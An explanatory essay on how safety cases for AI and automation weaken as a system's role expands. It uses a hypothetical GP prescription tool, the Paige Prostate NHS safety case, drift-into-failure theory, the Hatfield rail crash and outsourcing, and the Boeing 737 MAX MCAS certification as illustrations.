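# Step-by-step deployment of AI in clinical and infrastructure roles, and its effect on safety cases

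## Safety cases and what happens to them when a system's job grows

Step-by-step deployment means giving an AI system a modest job first and a larger one later. A hospital may bring in a tool to tidy up clinical notes and, a year later, let it suggest treatments. Each change to what the system does, for whom, where, or with how much human review is a step. In dangerous lines of work, someone usually has to show that a system is safe before it goes into use, and they make that argument in a document called a safety case. A safety case covers one job, and its argument may no longer hold if the job grows and nobody revises it.

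Safety cases predate the current wave of AI. In Britain they are mandatory in defence, nuclear power and railways, and NHS organisations in England need one to comply with DCB0160, a clinical safety standard for health IT. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) quotes the standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that "a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment". So it covers only the intended use, which is the purpose, users and conditions for which somebody assessed the system. Engineers call it scope creep when actual use grows beyond the assessed use. Under the requirements in NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, suppliers must also submit a safety case report and a hazard log, so that the organisation deploying the product can make its own assessment.

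### The parts of a safety case

In a hypothetical example, a general practice receives hundreds of requests a week for repeat prescriptions. It installs an AI tool that uses each request and the patient's record to draft a reply approving the prescription, refusing it or asking the patient to come in. A doctor reads every draft, then sends, edits or discards it.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Here it is a draft that approves a drug that has become unsafe for the patient, for example because a recent blood test shows failing kidneys. Safety engineers judge the risk by combining the hazard's probability with the severity of its consequences, then look for controls that lower either, such as the doctor's reading of the draft.

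Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems for the British defence laboratory Dstl, define the remaining parts of a safety case. A claim is an assertion about some property of the system. Evidence is the factual material, and the argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. "The system is adequately safe" is too vague for any test to support or refute, so a safety case divides it into smaller claims, each specific enough to check against evidence.

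For the prescription tool, one such claim might be that fewer than two requests in every 1,000 end with an unsafe approval reaching a patient. Suppose the practice has two pieces of evidence (all figures are made up). On old requests, the tool wrongly approved 10 in 1,000. In a trial, doctors who read the drafts caught nine out of ten wrong approvals. The practice can then multiply the 10 errors by the one in ten that doctors miss, and argue that one unsafe approval per 1,000 requests would reach a patient, which is under the limit.

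The multiplication depends on the assumption that a doctor reads every draft before it goes out. Bloomfield and colleagues use "assumption" to mean a claim that people assert without justifying it. The trial measured what doctors catch when they read, but not whether they keep reading. A reviewer of the case might object that on Monday mornings one doctor clears eighty drafts in ten minutes. Bloomfield and colleagues call such an objection a defeater, a reason the evidence might not support the claim, and they want the writers to record and answer defeaters in the case.

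A real case from the NHS is similar. Jia and colleagues studied the Paige Prostate Suite, software that marks suspected cancer on digital images of biopsies and grades it. They found eight hazards, from missed cancer to late output, and for seven of them they listed the same control, which is that the pathologist makes the final decision. They write that the risk ratings describe the position before any clinician steps in. Yet they rated the severity of late output as negligible because pathologists can go back to working without AI. They gave the same rating to a marker that points at healthy tissue on a slide with cancer elsewhere, because in the deployment so far pathologists had found the cancer anyway. They add that this rating would need to change if pathologists stopped searching the rest of the slide. The ratings are the qualitative judgement of a team that knew the product well (two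 of the paper's authors work for Paige), and they show that a severity score can contain an assumption about human work, where few readers would look for it.

### A ladder of roles

The tool in the general practice could hold any of six roles. The doctor's part shrinks from each to the next.

| Role | What the tool does | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical help | Sorts requests by drug and date | Decides and writes every reply |
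| Advice | Suggests approval or refusal, flags overdue blood tests | Decides and writes every reply with the suggestion in view |
| Action after prior review | Drafts the reply | Reads every draft before it goes out |
| Action with retrospective review | Sends the reply | Reads every reply afterwards |
| Action with sampling | Sends the reply | Reads a random share afterwards |
| Action alone | Sends the reply | Reads none as a matter of routine |

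The practice starts with action after prior review, in which a doctor checks each reply before the tool sends it. After an uneventful year, the partners want to free up their mornings, so they let the tool send replies immediately and have a doctor review the day's output in the evening. The software is unchanged. It still produces ten wrong approvals per 1,000 requests, and the doctors still find nine of them, but the assumption that they do so before the replies are sent no longer holds. All ten now reach the pharmacy before review, which is five times the limit in the original claim. The practice could try to save the claim by showing that it reaches patients before they take the first tablet, but that is a new claim and needs its own evidence.

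After another quiet year, the doctors read only one reply in ten, picked at random, so the safety case can no longer claim that a doctor reads every reply. Of the ten wrong approvals per 1,000 requests, on average one falls into the sample, where a doctor will probably catch it, and the other nine go uncorrected. The practice's error log, which used to show nine errors per 1,000 requests, now shows about one. A partner who forgets to multiply by ten could mistake the drop for an improvement and propose that the tool act alone. The doctors may also have become worse at catching errors through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement would have been better.

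### Four kinds of step

A system's job can grow in four ways: less human review, a new function, a new population or setting, and a new version of the software. These changes weaken different parts of the safety case.

When a system gains a function, its list of hazards goes out of date. If the prescription tool starts to propose dose changes, it can make errors that nobody listed when it only approved or refused. Even a safety improvement can add hazards. The British and European version of Paige's detection module, unlike the version approved in the United States, has an overlay that maps all the suspicious tissue on a slide. Jia and colleagues judged that the map lowered the risk from a misplaced marker, since it discourages pathologists from looking at only one spot. It also introduced three hazards, because the map can cover too little tissue, too much, or the wrong tissue.

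A new population or setting weakens the evidence. If the practice takes on a care home whose residents take a dozen drugs each, the test on old requests will have used requests from other patients. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, cite a study in which software classified skin lesions more accurately than clinicians on images similar to its training data, but did significantly worse on images from elsewhere. The setting can matter even when the patients are alike. One hospital in the Paige study did not allow the software access to patients' identities, so the hospital's IT systems had to remove them before sending a slide out and match the result to the patient when it came back. This created a new way for a result to be assigned to the wrong patient, so the hospital needed an extra control. Safety researchers do not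 always study the setting. Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 demonstration projects on AI and autonomous systems and found only one, on AI for the Welsh Ambulance Service, that had used a method to study the wider work system. Several of the projects were about algorithms and were not intended for deployment, so the count is weak evidence about commercial products.

Bloomfield and colleagues expect each new software version to undergo regression testing, which repeats earlier tests to show that the new version performs as well as the old. They also want the safety case updated and approved at the end of every change. They warn that the full effect of a change to a machine-learning component may be hard to determine. For example, an update to the prescription tool could leave the rate at ten wrong approvals per 1,000 but shift the errors to drugs with which the doctors are less alert to mistakes,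 and a test of the average rate alone would miss the shift.

Less human review is the easiest step to overlook because the product stays the same. Change control, the rules that decide which changes need a new safety review and who performs it, works well for software releases, which have a number and a date, but neither marks the point when a doctor begins to skim. Review can also be reduced without removing the reader. The US Food and Drug Administration approved Paige's detection module for second reads only, in which the pathologist forms a judgement and then checks it against the software. The British and European marks also allow concurrent reads, in which the pathologist sees the output while examining the slide. A pathologist signs the diagnosis in both arrangements, but only a second read guarantees a judgement formed without the software.

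### Two views of small steps

Safety specialists disagree about how a long series of such steps affects a system. Some think small steps escape review and their risks add up. The theory behind this view predates the current generation of clinical AI and comes from research into accidents with ships, aircraft and spacecraft.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argued that pressure to save money and effort steadily moves everyday work towards the boundary of safe operation. Where a system has several layers of defence, a breach in one has no visible effect, so the defences decay unnoticed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for what she found at NASA. She writes in *System Effects* that engineers judged a known flaw acceptable for years before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and again before the loss of Columbia, and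 that each safe return seemed to prove them right.

Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, calls the same slow movement "drift into failure" and adds that each success becomes the starting point for the next small departure. His example is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed in 2000 after a poorly greased screw assembly in the tail gave way. The manufacturer had recommended greasing it every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1985 the interval was 700 hours. It then rose to 1,000, 1,200 and 1,600 hours, and in 1996 to eight months, or about 2,550 hours. No single increase after 1985 exceeded about 60 per cent.

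People did review the steps in these cases, but they measured each one against the last, so "escape review" is not quite the right description. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that Vaughan looked for broken rules and found that NASA had a clear decision-making structure and consistently followed it. NASA's formal flight reviews passed the flaws because the reviewers depended on the project teams for information. At Alaska Airlines, the regulator agreed to longer gaps between the checks that would have revealed wear. More reviews that compared each step with the last would not obviously have helped. Rasmussen's remedy was to make the boundary visible to the people working near it. In the general practice, that would mean comparing this year's unsafe approvals with the limit in the original claim rather than with last year's log.

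The weak point of drift theory is its evidence. Drift theorists work backwards from disasters, so their cases cannot show how many organisations relaxed a precaution and were right to do so. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. This suggests that the theory is coherent, but a simulation built on Rasmussen's assumptions cannot establish how common drift is.

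The opposing view is that small steps are the careful way to proceed. If a small step goes wrong, few people are exposed and the organisation can reverse it. Small steps also produce evidence about real patients and overworked staff that laboratory tests cannot supply. A practice that let its tool act alone from the first day would discover the ten errors only after they had reached patients. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend phased roll-out for machine-learning changes because the effects are hard to foresee. In the Paige study, deployment let the team replace one general hazard from the development log, false grading or measurement of cancer, with four more specific ones.

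Supporters of this view think the sequence of small steps must meet certain conditions. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) sets out four phases for clinical AI. Developers first validate each component. The system then runs silently, with its recommendations hidden from clinicians. The third phase is a prospective study in which clinicians keep authority. The last is monitoring, with triggers for suspension or withdrawal fixed in advance. Every transition needs acceptance criteria, named clinical and technical owners, and a way to reverse it. The nuclear industry similarly uses periodic reviews and hold points, which are stages that may not begin until a named party gives permission.

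The same paper states that a successful silent phase does not by itself justify live use. Clinicians don't see the system's recommendations during this phase, so it can't show whether they would misuse them. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) frames this as a question for developers and hospitals about what evidence is sufficient for the next level of action. In the general practice, a year in which a doctor read every draft gives a fair idea of how often the drafts are wrong, but not of how quickly the practice can reach a patient who already has the tablets.

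## Outsourced rail maintenance and hospital services in Britain

Long before AI, organisations handed over safety-critical work in stages, usually to contractors. One of the best-documented cases is British rail maintenance. British Rail, the state company that ran the whole network, employed the people who inspected the rails, those who repaired them and the engineers who decided when to replace them. In the mid-1990s the government broke the company up, and this work passed to separate firms under separate contracts. On 17 October 2000 a rail that the industry already knew to be in poor condition broke under an express train near Hatfield, north of London, killing four passengers.

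### How the work left British Rail

In 1994 the government transferred the rail network to a new company, Railtrack, which it privatised two years later. Railtrack owned the track but contracted out all the physical work on it. British Rail's maintenance staff went into seven units, which six contracting companies bought. In September 1995 these companies took on 35 contracts, each for maintaining the track in one part of the country. Separate contracts covered renewal, the replacement of worn-out track.

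The journalist Richard Hope, who interviewed the executive later in charge of reversing the policy, reports that the contractors received British Rail's maintenance management systems and most of its engineering records, along with staff. Railtrack kept very little engineering expertise. The planners had assumed that contractors would take most decisions and monitor their own work, while Railtrack judged them on broad outputs such as minutes of delay to trains. Delay figures do not distinguish a badly cracked rail from a sound one until it breaks, and slowing trains over the cracked rail makes the figures worse.

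The contracts paid a lump sum that shrank over time, because Railtrack expected private firms to cut costs by 30 per cent. Iain Coucher, the executive whom Hope interviewed, said that by about 1997 the contractors were losing money and cutting labour costs where they could. Their combined workforce fell from about 18,000 at privatisation to about 12,000 in 1999. They later had to rehire, but much of the experience had gone. The contracts also left out heavy maintenance, which extends the life of ageing track. A contractor on a fixed price would say that a stretch of track was too old to maintain and needed renewal, and Railtrack would reply that it could still be maintained, without knowing its condition.

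When the contracts came up for renewal around 1999, the contractors had five years of cost data and raised their prices sharply. The economic regulator had also decided to double the penalties for poor performance. In many areas, Railtrack responded by paying contractors their costs plus a margin and taking on the penalty risk itself, with each region negotiating its own version. Coucher saw performance fall in the summer of 2000 and blamed this on contractors no longer having a reason to maintain the track.

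Coucher was defending a decision to take the work back, so his account needs support from other sources. The National Audit Office's *Network Rail* (2004), a report by Parliament's spending watchdog, lists lost engineering skills and poor knowledge of the network's condition among the causes of Railtrack's failure. In June 2002 a government minister told the House of Lords that Railtrack itself had acknowledged leaving too many decisions to contractors and inspecting too little of their work (Hansard, 2002).

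Nobody was clearly responsible for asking whether the new structure as a whole was safe. Roger Kemp points out in *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* that the safety regulator has for years advised company directors to consider safety when they reorganise a business. He finds no equivalent requirement for a government that reorganises an entire industry by legislation.

### The safety-case regime of 1994

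Regulations made in 1994 set up a formal system of safety review for the railway, based on a chain of safety cases. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the state safety regulator, had to accept Railtrack's safety case for the network before Railtrack could let trains run. Train operators then wrote their own safety cases and sent them to Railtrack for acceptance.

Acceptance legally meant only that Railtrack was satisfied that an operator's written procedures, if properly carried out, would allow Railtrack to meet any of its own safety duties they affected. Railtrack's own safety case had to describe how it would make sure that operators followed the procedures.

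Maintenance contractors did not have to write safety cases. That duty applied only to organisations that controlled the infrastructure, ran trains or ran stations, and not to firms that inspected the track for defects. The contractors had duties under general health and safety law, and separate regulations covered the competence of people doing safety-critical work. But Railtrack had to make the argument that the contractors' work kept the track safe, even though it had few engineers left who could judge that work. The National Audit Office's *Ensuring that Railtrack maintain and renew the railway network* (2000), published six months before the crash, states that Railtrack was responsible for overseeing the safety of contractors' operations.

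Critics of the regime concentrated instead on Railtrack's conflict of interest, since it earned its income from the train companies whose safety cases it accepted. The criticism became much harder to resist after October 1999, when two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in west London and 31 people died. The government then made the HSE responsible for accepting train operators' safety cases. *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000* also kept the HSE responsible for accepting the infrastructure controller's safety case, as it had been under the 1994 rules.

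The reform dealt with the conflict of interest, but it would probably not have prevented Hatfield. Track maintenance came under Railtrack's own safety case, which an independent regulator had been responsible for accepting from the start. After the crash, the official investigators asked the HSE to assess, as part of Railtrack's safety case, how the industry ensured that everyone responsible for track maintenance was competent. They also wanted later inspections to cover whether those arrangements worked. Until then, independent acceptance of the safety case seems not to have provided enough information about the people doing the work.

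### The rail at Hatfield

A train wheel touches the rail over a very small area, so the steel there is under great pressure. Wheels also push and pull along the surface when the train accelerates or brakes. After enough wheels have passed, fine cracks appear, a process engineers call rolling contact fatigue. Some cracks eventually turn downwards into the rail, and a rail with many of them can shatter. British Rail's research centre had studied the problem in the 1970s, so the industry already knew about it.

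The cracks at Hatfield were on a curve of the East Coast Main Line, where trains ran at 185 km/h. Bradley writes in *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era* that somebody spotted the defects 11 months before the crash and that the rail was due for replacement. New rails were available but never reached the right place for installation, and nobody slowed the trains.

According to the Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002), the direct cause was that a train had travelled at the permitted speed over a rail already identified as being in poor condition, when the railway should have either replaced the rail or imposed a temporary speed restriction. The inspection had at least found the bad rail, and the failure was in not acting on that finding. The board asked Railtrack to specify who was responsible for imposing speed restrictions on badly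 deteriorated track, which suggests that this had not been clear enough.

There were warnings about the wider network too. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Hatfield report* records that the rail industry's own inquiry found evidence that Railtrack knew about cracks two years before the derailment. In May 1999 Railtrack's head of track said that insufficiently skilled work was causing more rails to break. A December 1999 letter warned that Railtrack's track standard did not adequately protect against this kind of fatigue. Two months before the crash, the economic regulator expressed alarm at the rise in broken rails and, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Track record*, found that Railtrack had tolerated large numbers of defects.

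Railtrack also employed people to audit the contractor. Kemp quotes two managers in the zone that included Hatfield, whose statements to investigators are recorded in the official final report of 2006. One said he could not follow discussions of track work because they were too technical. The other, the zone's quality standards manager, said "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety", although the job description for that post specified excellent knowledge of railway engineering safety.

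Railtrack was like a general practice that has its prescription tool's drafts checked by someone who cannot tell a safe prescription from a dangerous one. The check still takes place, so an outside reviewer who asked only whether the procedure existed would find nothing wrong.

When the rail broke, the locomotive and the first two coaches stayed on the track, but the coaches behind them derailed. The four people who died were all in the buffet car, which struck two of the structures that carry the overhead line. More than 70 people were injured. Railtrack did not know how many other rails might fail in the same way, so it imposed more than 1,800 emergency speed restrictions and began replacing track across the country. Public Finance's *MPs give Railtrack a rough ride* (2000) reported that a committee of MPs found it hard to see why such extensive emergency repairs were necessary if the earlier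 maintenance arrangements had been adequate. The disruption and rising costs helped to ruin Railtrack, and in October 2001 the High Court put it into administration.

### Who answered for the crash

In 2003 prosecutors charged five managers and two companies with manslaughter and breaches of health and safety law. The companies were the Balfour Beatty division that had maintained the track and Network Rail, which had taken over Railtrack. The manslaughter case against Network Rail ended before the trial, and in July 2005 the judge told the jury to acquit the remaining defendants of manslaughter. Balfour Beatty then pleaded guilty to the health and safety charge, and in September the jury convicted Network Rail of breaching the same law. The court fined Balfour Beatty £10 million and Network Rail £3.5 million. The trade magazine Building reported a year later that Balfour Beatty's fine had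 come down to £7.5 million.

The companies were therefore held responsible for the crash, and no individual was convicted of manslaughter. Network Rail, which did not exist when the rail broke, was penalised for the failings of a company that had already collapsed.

The 2006 report blamed Balfour Beatty for failing to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail, and Railtrack for failing to manage Balfour Beatty. Kemp does not dispute either finding, but he thinks the inquiry was too narrow. The report's 250 pages contain almost nothing on how ordinary running had come to produce dangerous cracks. Wheel shape, train suspension and track condition all affect how cracks grow, and after privatisation different companies controlled them. Under British Rail, the chairman was ultimately accountable for all of it, and every department could call on the same research centre. Kemp argues that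 in the new structure these responsibilities came together only in the government's transport department, and no single person or organisation was accountable for the safety of the whole railway.

### Taking the work back

Network Rail took over in October 2002 and reversed the policy in stages. It first tried a new form of contract under which it decided what to renew and in what order, while contractors still inspected the track and did routine repairs. In June 2003 it also began employing maintenance staff directly in one area, based on Reading. On 24 October 2003 it announced that it would bring all maintenance in-house, which meant moving some 16,500 people from seven contractors, though renewal stayed outsourced.

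This time the reorganisation itself had a safety review. Coucher told Hope that the railway inspectorate was helping to validate the new organisation, and that he had personally read every rewritten job description. He also reported that delays in the Reading area fell by 38 per cent in the 24 weeks to the end of March 2004 compared with the year before, against about 20 per cent elsewhere. He admitted that in-house maintenance did not account for all of the difference. Railtrack had learned little about cracks from its delay figures, so these results are better evidence of punctuality than of safety.

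The original financial case for outsourcing had failed by then. Maintenance cost £1.32 billion in 2003–04, 50 per cent more in real terms than in 1995–96. Railtrack had expected to save 30 per cent. Part of the increase paid for repairing a network that was in worse condition than anyone had realised.

### Whether outsourcing was the cause

This history does not prove that safety-critical work should stay in-house, though the later record seems at first to support that view. *Remembering Hatfield*, written by the rail industry's safety body, RSSB, for the twentieth anniversary, reports that broken rails fell from an average of 750 a year over 40 years to an average of about 150 a year over eight years. But the 40-year period must reach well back into British Rail's time, when the state company employed its own maintenance staff, so direct employment alone evidently did not keep the number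 low. Network Rail also had far more money. Kemp describes a programme of rail replacement and grinding more intensive than either predecessor's, which required heavy investment and a 200 per cent increase in subsidy.

Other evidence supports this. Railway Gazette reports that only two people died in derailments caused by broken rails between 1967 and the Hatfield accident, so a few years without a fatal accident after 1995 would have been very weak evidence that Railtrack's arrangements were safe. British Rail had never included rolling contact fatigue in its specifications for new trains. Coucher said that in East Anglia, where a contractor still did the maintenance, the stricter 2003 contract was working very well and the condition of the track was recovering. In February 2007, after maintenance had been brought back in-house, a train derailed at Grayrigg in Cumbria. SHP's *Design flaw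 and inspection failure caused Grayrigg derailment* reports that a missed track inspection was a key factor, and that accident investigators found Network Rail did not fully understand the type of component that failed.

The harm therefore came more from ignorance of the equipment than from who employed the workers. Outsourcing caused harm largely because Railtrack gave up the ability to judge the work, which it did deliberately because paying for duplicate expertise would have reduced the savings. Coucher took a similar view. He told Hope that outsourcing maintenance was not wrong as such, provided that the client specified the work more closely and kept more of the decisions, but that nobody should outsource a problem they have not managed to fix themselves.

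### Cleaning and treatment in the NHS

Hatfield is a single case, but hospital cleaning allows a comparison between many organisations, because some English NHS trusts (the bodies that run hospitals) outsourced it and others kept it in-house. *Outsourcing cleaning services increases MRSA incidence* (Toffolutti, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) compared 126 acute trusts between 2010 and 2014. MRSA is a bacterium that resists several common antibiotics and can cause serious infections in hospital patients. The study combined the number of MRSA cases per 100,000 days that patients spent in hospital beds with surveys in which patients and staff rated cleanliness. Trusts that outsourced had more MRSA and fewer cleaning staff.

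The shortage of cleaners makes a causal explanation plausible. A firm that wins a contract on price can save money by employing fewer people, as the rail contractors did, and dirtier wards can spread infection. But the trusts were not randomly assigned to outsource or keep cleaning in-house, so the study's design cannot justify the word "increases" in its title. A trust under financial pressure may be more likely both to outsource cleaning and to be short of nurses, or a trust with a dirty hospital may hire a contractor to improve it. *Not in their hands only*, a paper on the ethics of hospital hygiene, collects research linking the quality of cleaning to bed turnover, the number of isolation rooms, storage space and how rushed staff are. If outsourcing trusts differed in these respects, those differences could explain some or all of the gap in infections. A stronger test would follow trusts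 that switched arrangements and compare each with its own past.

Goodair and Reeves (2022), in *Outsourcing health-care services to the private sector and treatable mortality rates in England*, studied the local bodies that bought care for the NHS from 2013 to 2020. Where a larger share of spending went to private companies, the rate of treatable deaths (deaths that timely and effective care should usually prevent) tended to be higher the following year. Because the spending came first, it is harder to argue that the deaths led to the outsourcing. A third factor, such as a decline in local hospitals, could still explain both. The decline would lengthen waiting lists, which the purchasing body would use private providers to shorten, and would later cause the deaths. Total spending also includes services, such as cataract surgery, that can hardly affect survival.

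The two hospital studies share an author, so they are not fully independent. They make it less likely that the railway was an exception, but neither could show what went wrong inside an organisation, whereas the Hatfield investigation did. It would be wrong to use them to estimate how much harm outsourcing does.

### From contractors to AI suppliers

A hospital that gives work to an AI system can lose knowledge as Railtrack did. The supplier usually knows how the system performs, what has changed between versions and which errors other customers have reported. If the hospital also moves or dismisses the people who used to do the work, it may have nobody left who can judge whether the supplier's reassurances are true. This loss to the organisation is separate from any decline in the skill of the doctors who stay.

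The Hatfield board's recommendations on contracts would apply, with little rewording, to a hospital buying AI. According to the Health and Safety Commission, the board wanted Railtrack to have systems that gave it direct access to basic facts, such as the number of track defects, and to keep that information when a contractor changed. It wanted evaluation to rely more on watching the work and examining the results. Changes to safety standards were to reach contractors quickly, without a lengthy renegotiation, and Railtrack was to check its contracts for incentives that worked against keeping track in good condition. A general practice that pays for its prescription tool by the number of minutes saved creates a similar incentive, because the tool saves the most time when it approves requests without asking the patient to come in.

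Responsibility can also split in the same way. Suppose the tool's supplier reports in a technical bulletin that the tool handles kidney patients badly. The practice's IT contractor receives the bulletin, but the doctors never see it. All three parties have acted defensibly, yet the known fault stays in service, much as the rail did while its replacement lay elsewhere.

A client of an AI supplier has one advantage over Railtrack, because software can record every output and the information it was based on. Railtrack often did not know what people were doing out on the line. The record helps only if the contract gives the client access to it and the client employs someone who can interpret it.

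Other safeguards do not transfer so easily to AI systems. Investigators could ask Railtrack's managers what they understood about track, and the answers were some of the most useful evidence in the case. An AI system can produce an explanation on request, but it may not describe how the system reached its output. The Hatfield board proposed a national accreditation scheme for rail examiners. An accredited examiner normally keeps the same skills from week to week, but a software update can change how an AI system performs overnight. Prosecutors cannot charge an AI system, though they can charge the company that supplies it or the hospital that uses it, as they charged Balfour Beatty and Network Rail.

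The railway was also able to bring maintenance back in-house, because much of the knowledge that Railtrack had given away to other companies was still held by people who wanted to work on the railway. When the contractor Jarvis handed over its maintenance work in April 2004, about 3,250 of its staff transferred to Network Rail, and Coucher told Hope that all but 14 of those due to move had done so. A hospital that withdraws an AI system after several years regains no such workforce, so it has to train people again unless it has kept some who can do the job.

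## The Boeing 737 MAX flight control software

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner entered service in 2017 with flight control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). During development, MCAS had grown from a minor aid for rare manoeuvres into a system that could put the aircraft into a dive. It was conventional automation that followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea shortly after take-off. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes into its flight. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

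Two investigations reconstructed how MCAS grew. For the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign regulators examined the certification documents. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by its Democratic staff, draws on internal emails and interviews, so it has more detail on who knew what.

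### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Boeing was losing ground to a more fuel-efficient Airbus, and decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so engineers had to mount the engines higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If the angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls, losing lift.

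The problem first appeared in a test manoeuvre, a tightening turn at high speed, when pilots felt the resistance on the control column slacken. The FAA requires smooth resistance in this turn. Boeing tried fitting small metal vanes to the wings, but they didn't help enough, so it turned to software called MCAS. When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) states that MCAS was intended to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

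### Certification by differences and by delegation

The FAA approved the MAX as a derivative of an aircraft it first certified in 1967. For a derivative, the manufacturer has to show that the parts it changed, and any parts those changes affect, meet the rules. The FAA does not reassess the rest. US regulators clear many medical devices in a similar way, by comparing them with an earlier device.

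Reviewing only the parts of an aircraft that are changed, or affected by a change, avoids proving again what decades of service have already shown. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this method worked for separate changes but dealt poorly with their cumulative effect and the demands they placed on pilots. The method also left out the angle-of-attack sensors that MCAS relied on. They were the same as on the previous 737, and adding MCAS did not alter them, so they counted as neither changed nor affected, even though a sensor fault could now cause MCAS to move the horizontal stabilizer. The panel recommended that reviewers also examine anything that affects the changed parts.

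The other rule allows the FAA to delegate approvals to a manufacturer's own employees, known at Boeing as authorised representatives, who are supposed to act for the regulator. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans. Most aviation regulators delegate, and the panel did not consider the amount of delegation unsafe in itself, provided the regulator stays involved. But the FAA office overseeing Boeing was short of specialists, and some of its engineers had little experience with key technical aspects of the programme.

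The FAA had originally kept approval authority over two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of the first to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the second because of errors, and in the same response delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. Boeing had already expanded MCAS by then, and the FAA certified the aircraft that March.

### From high-speed turns to low-speed flight

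MCAS could originally act only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, a combination airline pilots rarely encounter. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing assessed the hazard in a simulator in 2012, using a high-speed turn.

Boeing described MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing function, the speed trim system. This was technically correct, but according to minutes from 2013, Boeing staff also worried that if they emphasised that MCAS was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They agreed to present it outside the company as an addition to speed trim, and an authorised representative accepted the plan. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in a 2020 report, quoted by the House committee, that FAA engineers did not review MCAS in detail as a result. None of the certification's 88 issue papers,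 the documents in which the FAA and a manufacturer settle difficult questions, dealt specifically with MCAS.

Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief engineer, Michael Teal, approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speed and without the g-force of a hard turn. Air pushes less strongly on the tail at low speed, so the stabiliser has to move further for the same effect. The redesign therefore raised the limit on its movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees per activation.

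The larger limit made the aircraft's safety depend much more on how quickly the pilot reacted. The Joint Authorities Technical Review puts the speed of the movement at 0.27 degrees per second. If the original version moved at the same speed, a false activation would have stopped by itself after just over two seconds, before most pilots could react. Under the new limit, it could continue for more than nine seconds. A pilot who stepped in after four seconds would have to correct about 1.1 degrees, and after ten seconds the full 2.5.

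The panel found that Boeing did not consistently update the hazard assessment and the system safety assessment as the design changed, and that nobody had identified the possible effects on the crew's workload. Boeing revised its internal requirements document for MCAS six times between 2015 and 2018, both before and after the redesign. The passage on how pilots coped with a runaway stabiliser stayed almost the same and still relied on tests in high-speed turns, so Boeing was applying evidence for the old intended use to a new one.

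What the FAA knew is more disputed. Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA of the low-speed extension many times, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded MCAS in flight tests. The panel found that the certification plans and some safety documents did not describe the extension. Both accounts can be true, since the panel thought that information about MCAS reached separate groups within the FAA in fragments, which made it hard for anyone there to see what the system could do. The panel also could not tell how Boeing and the FAA chose what to show the FAA's engineers. It suggested objective criteria for involving them when a design changes, somewhat like the screening of proposed changes at nuclear plants.

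### One sensor and a four-second pilot

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked by email whether this left MCAS vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. When another engineer raised the issue of faulty readings in June 2016, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a military tanker. It took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the column.

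Boeing could justify using a single sensor because it had rated a false activation as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic". FAA guidance does not allow the failure of one component to cause a catastrophe, meaning multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft. Boeing chose the lower rating because it assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation within about four seconds as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they had learned to handle.

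A hazardous failure must have a probability of no more than one in 10 million. Boeing's calculation included a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the unusual part of its flight range where the failure was hazardous, so the fault itself could be as likely as one in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one in 1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not a standard basis for this kind of calculation. Both accidents began soon after take-off, when a false sensor reading made an ordinary climb look like a dangerous one.

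The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, which allows one second to notice a fault and three to react. The panel found no studies to support these figures. The three-second reaction time dated back decades, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots also know which fault is coming, unlike airline pilots on routine flights.

Boeing had evidence against the assumption from the beginning. In the 2012 simulator sessions, one test pilot dealt with the runaway in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and judged the result catastrophic. An engineer asked colleagues whether they should raise the classification, since some pilots might not recognise the problem in time, but they did not. All six revisions of the requirements document mentioned the slow reaction, and at least four authorised representatives prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies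 of them. The House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing could find no record of having shared the documents, though no rule specifically required it to.

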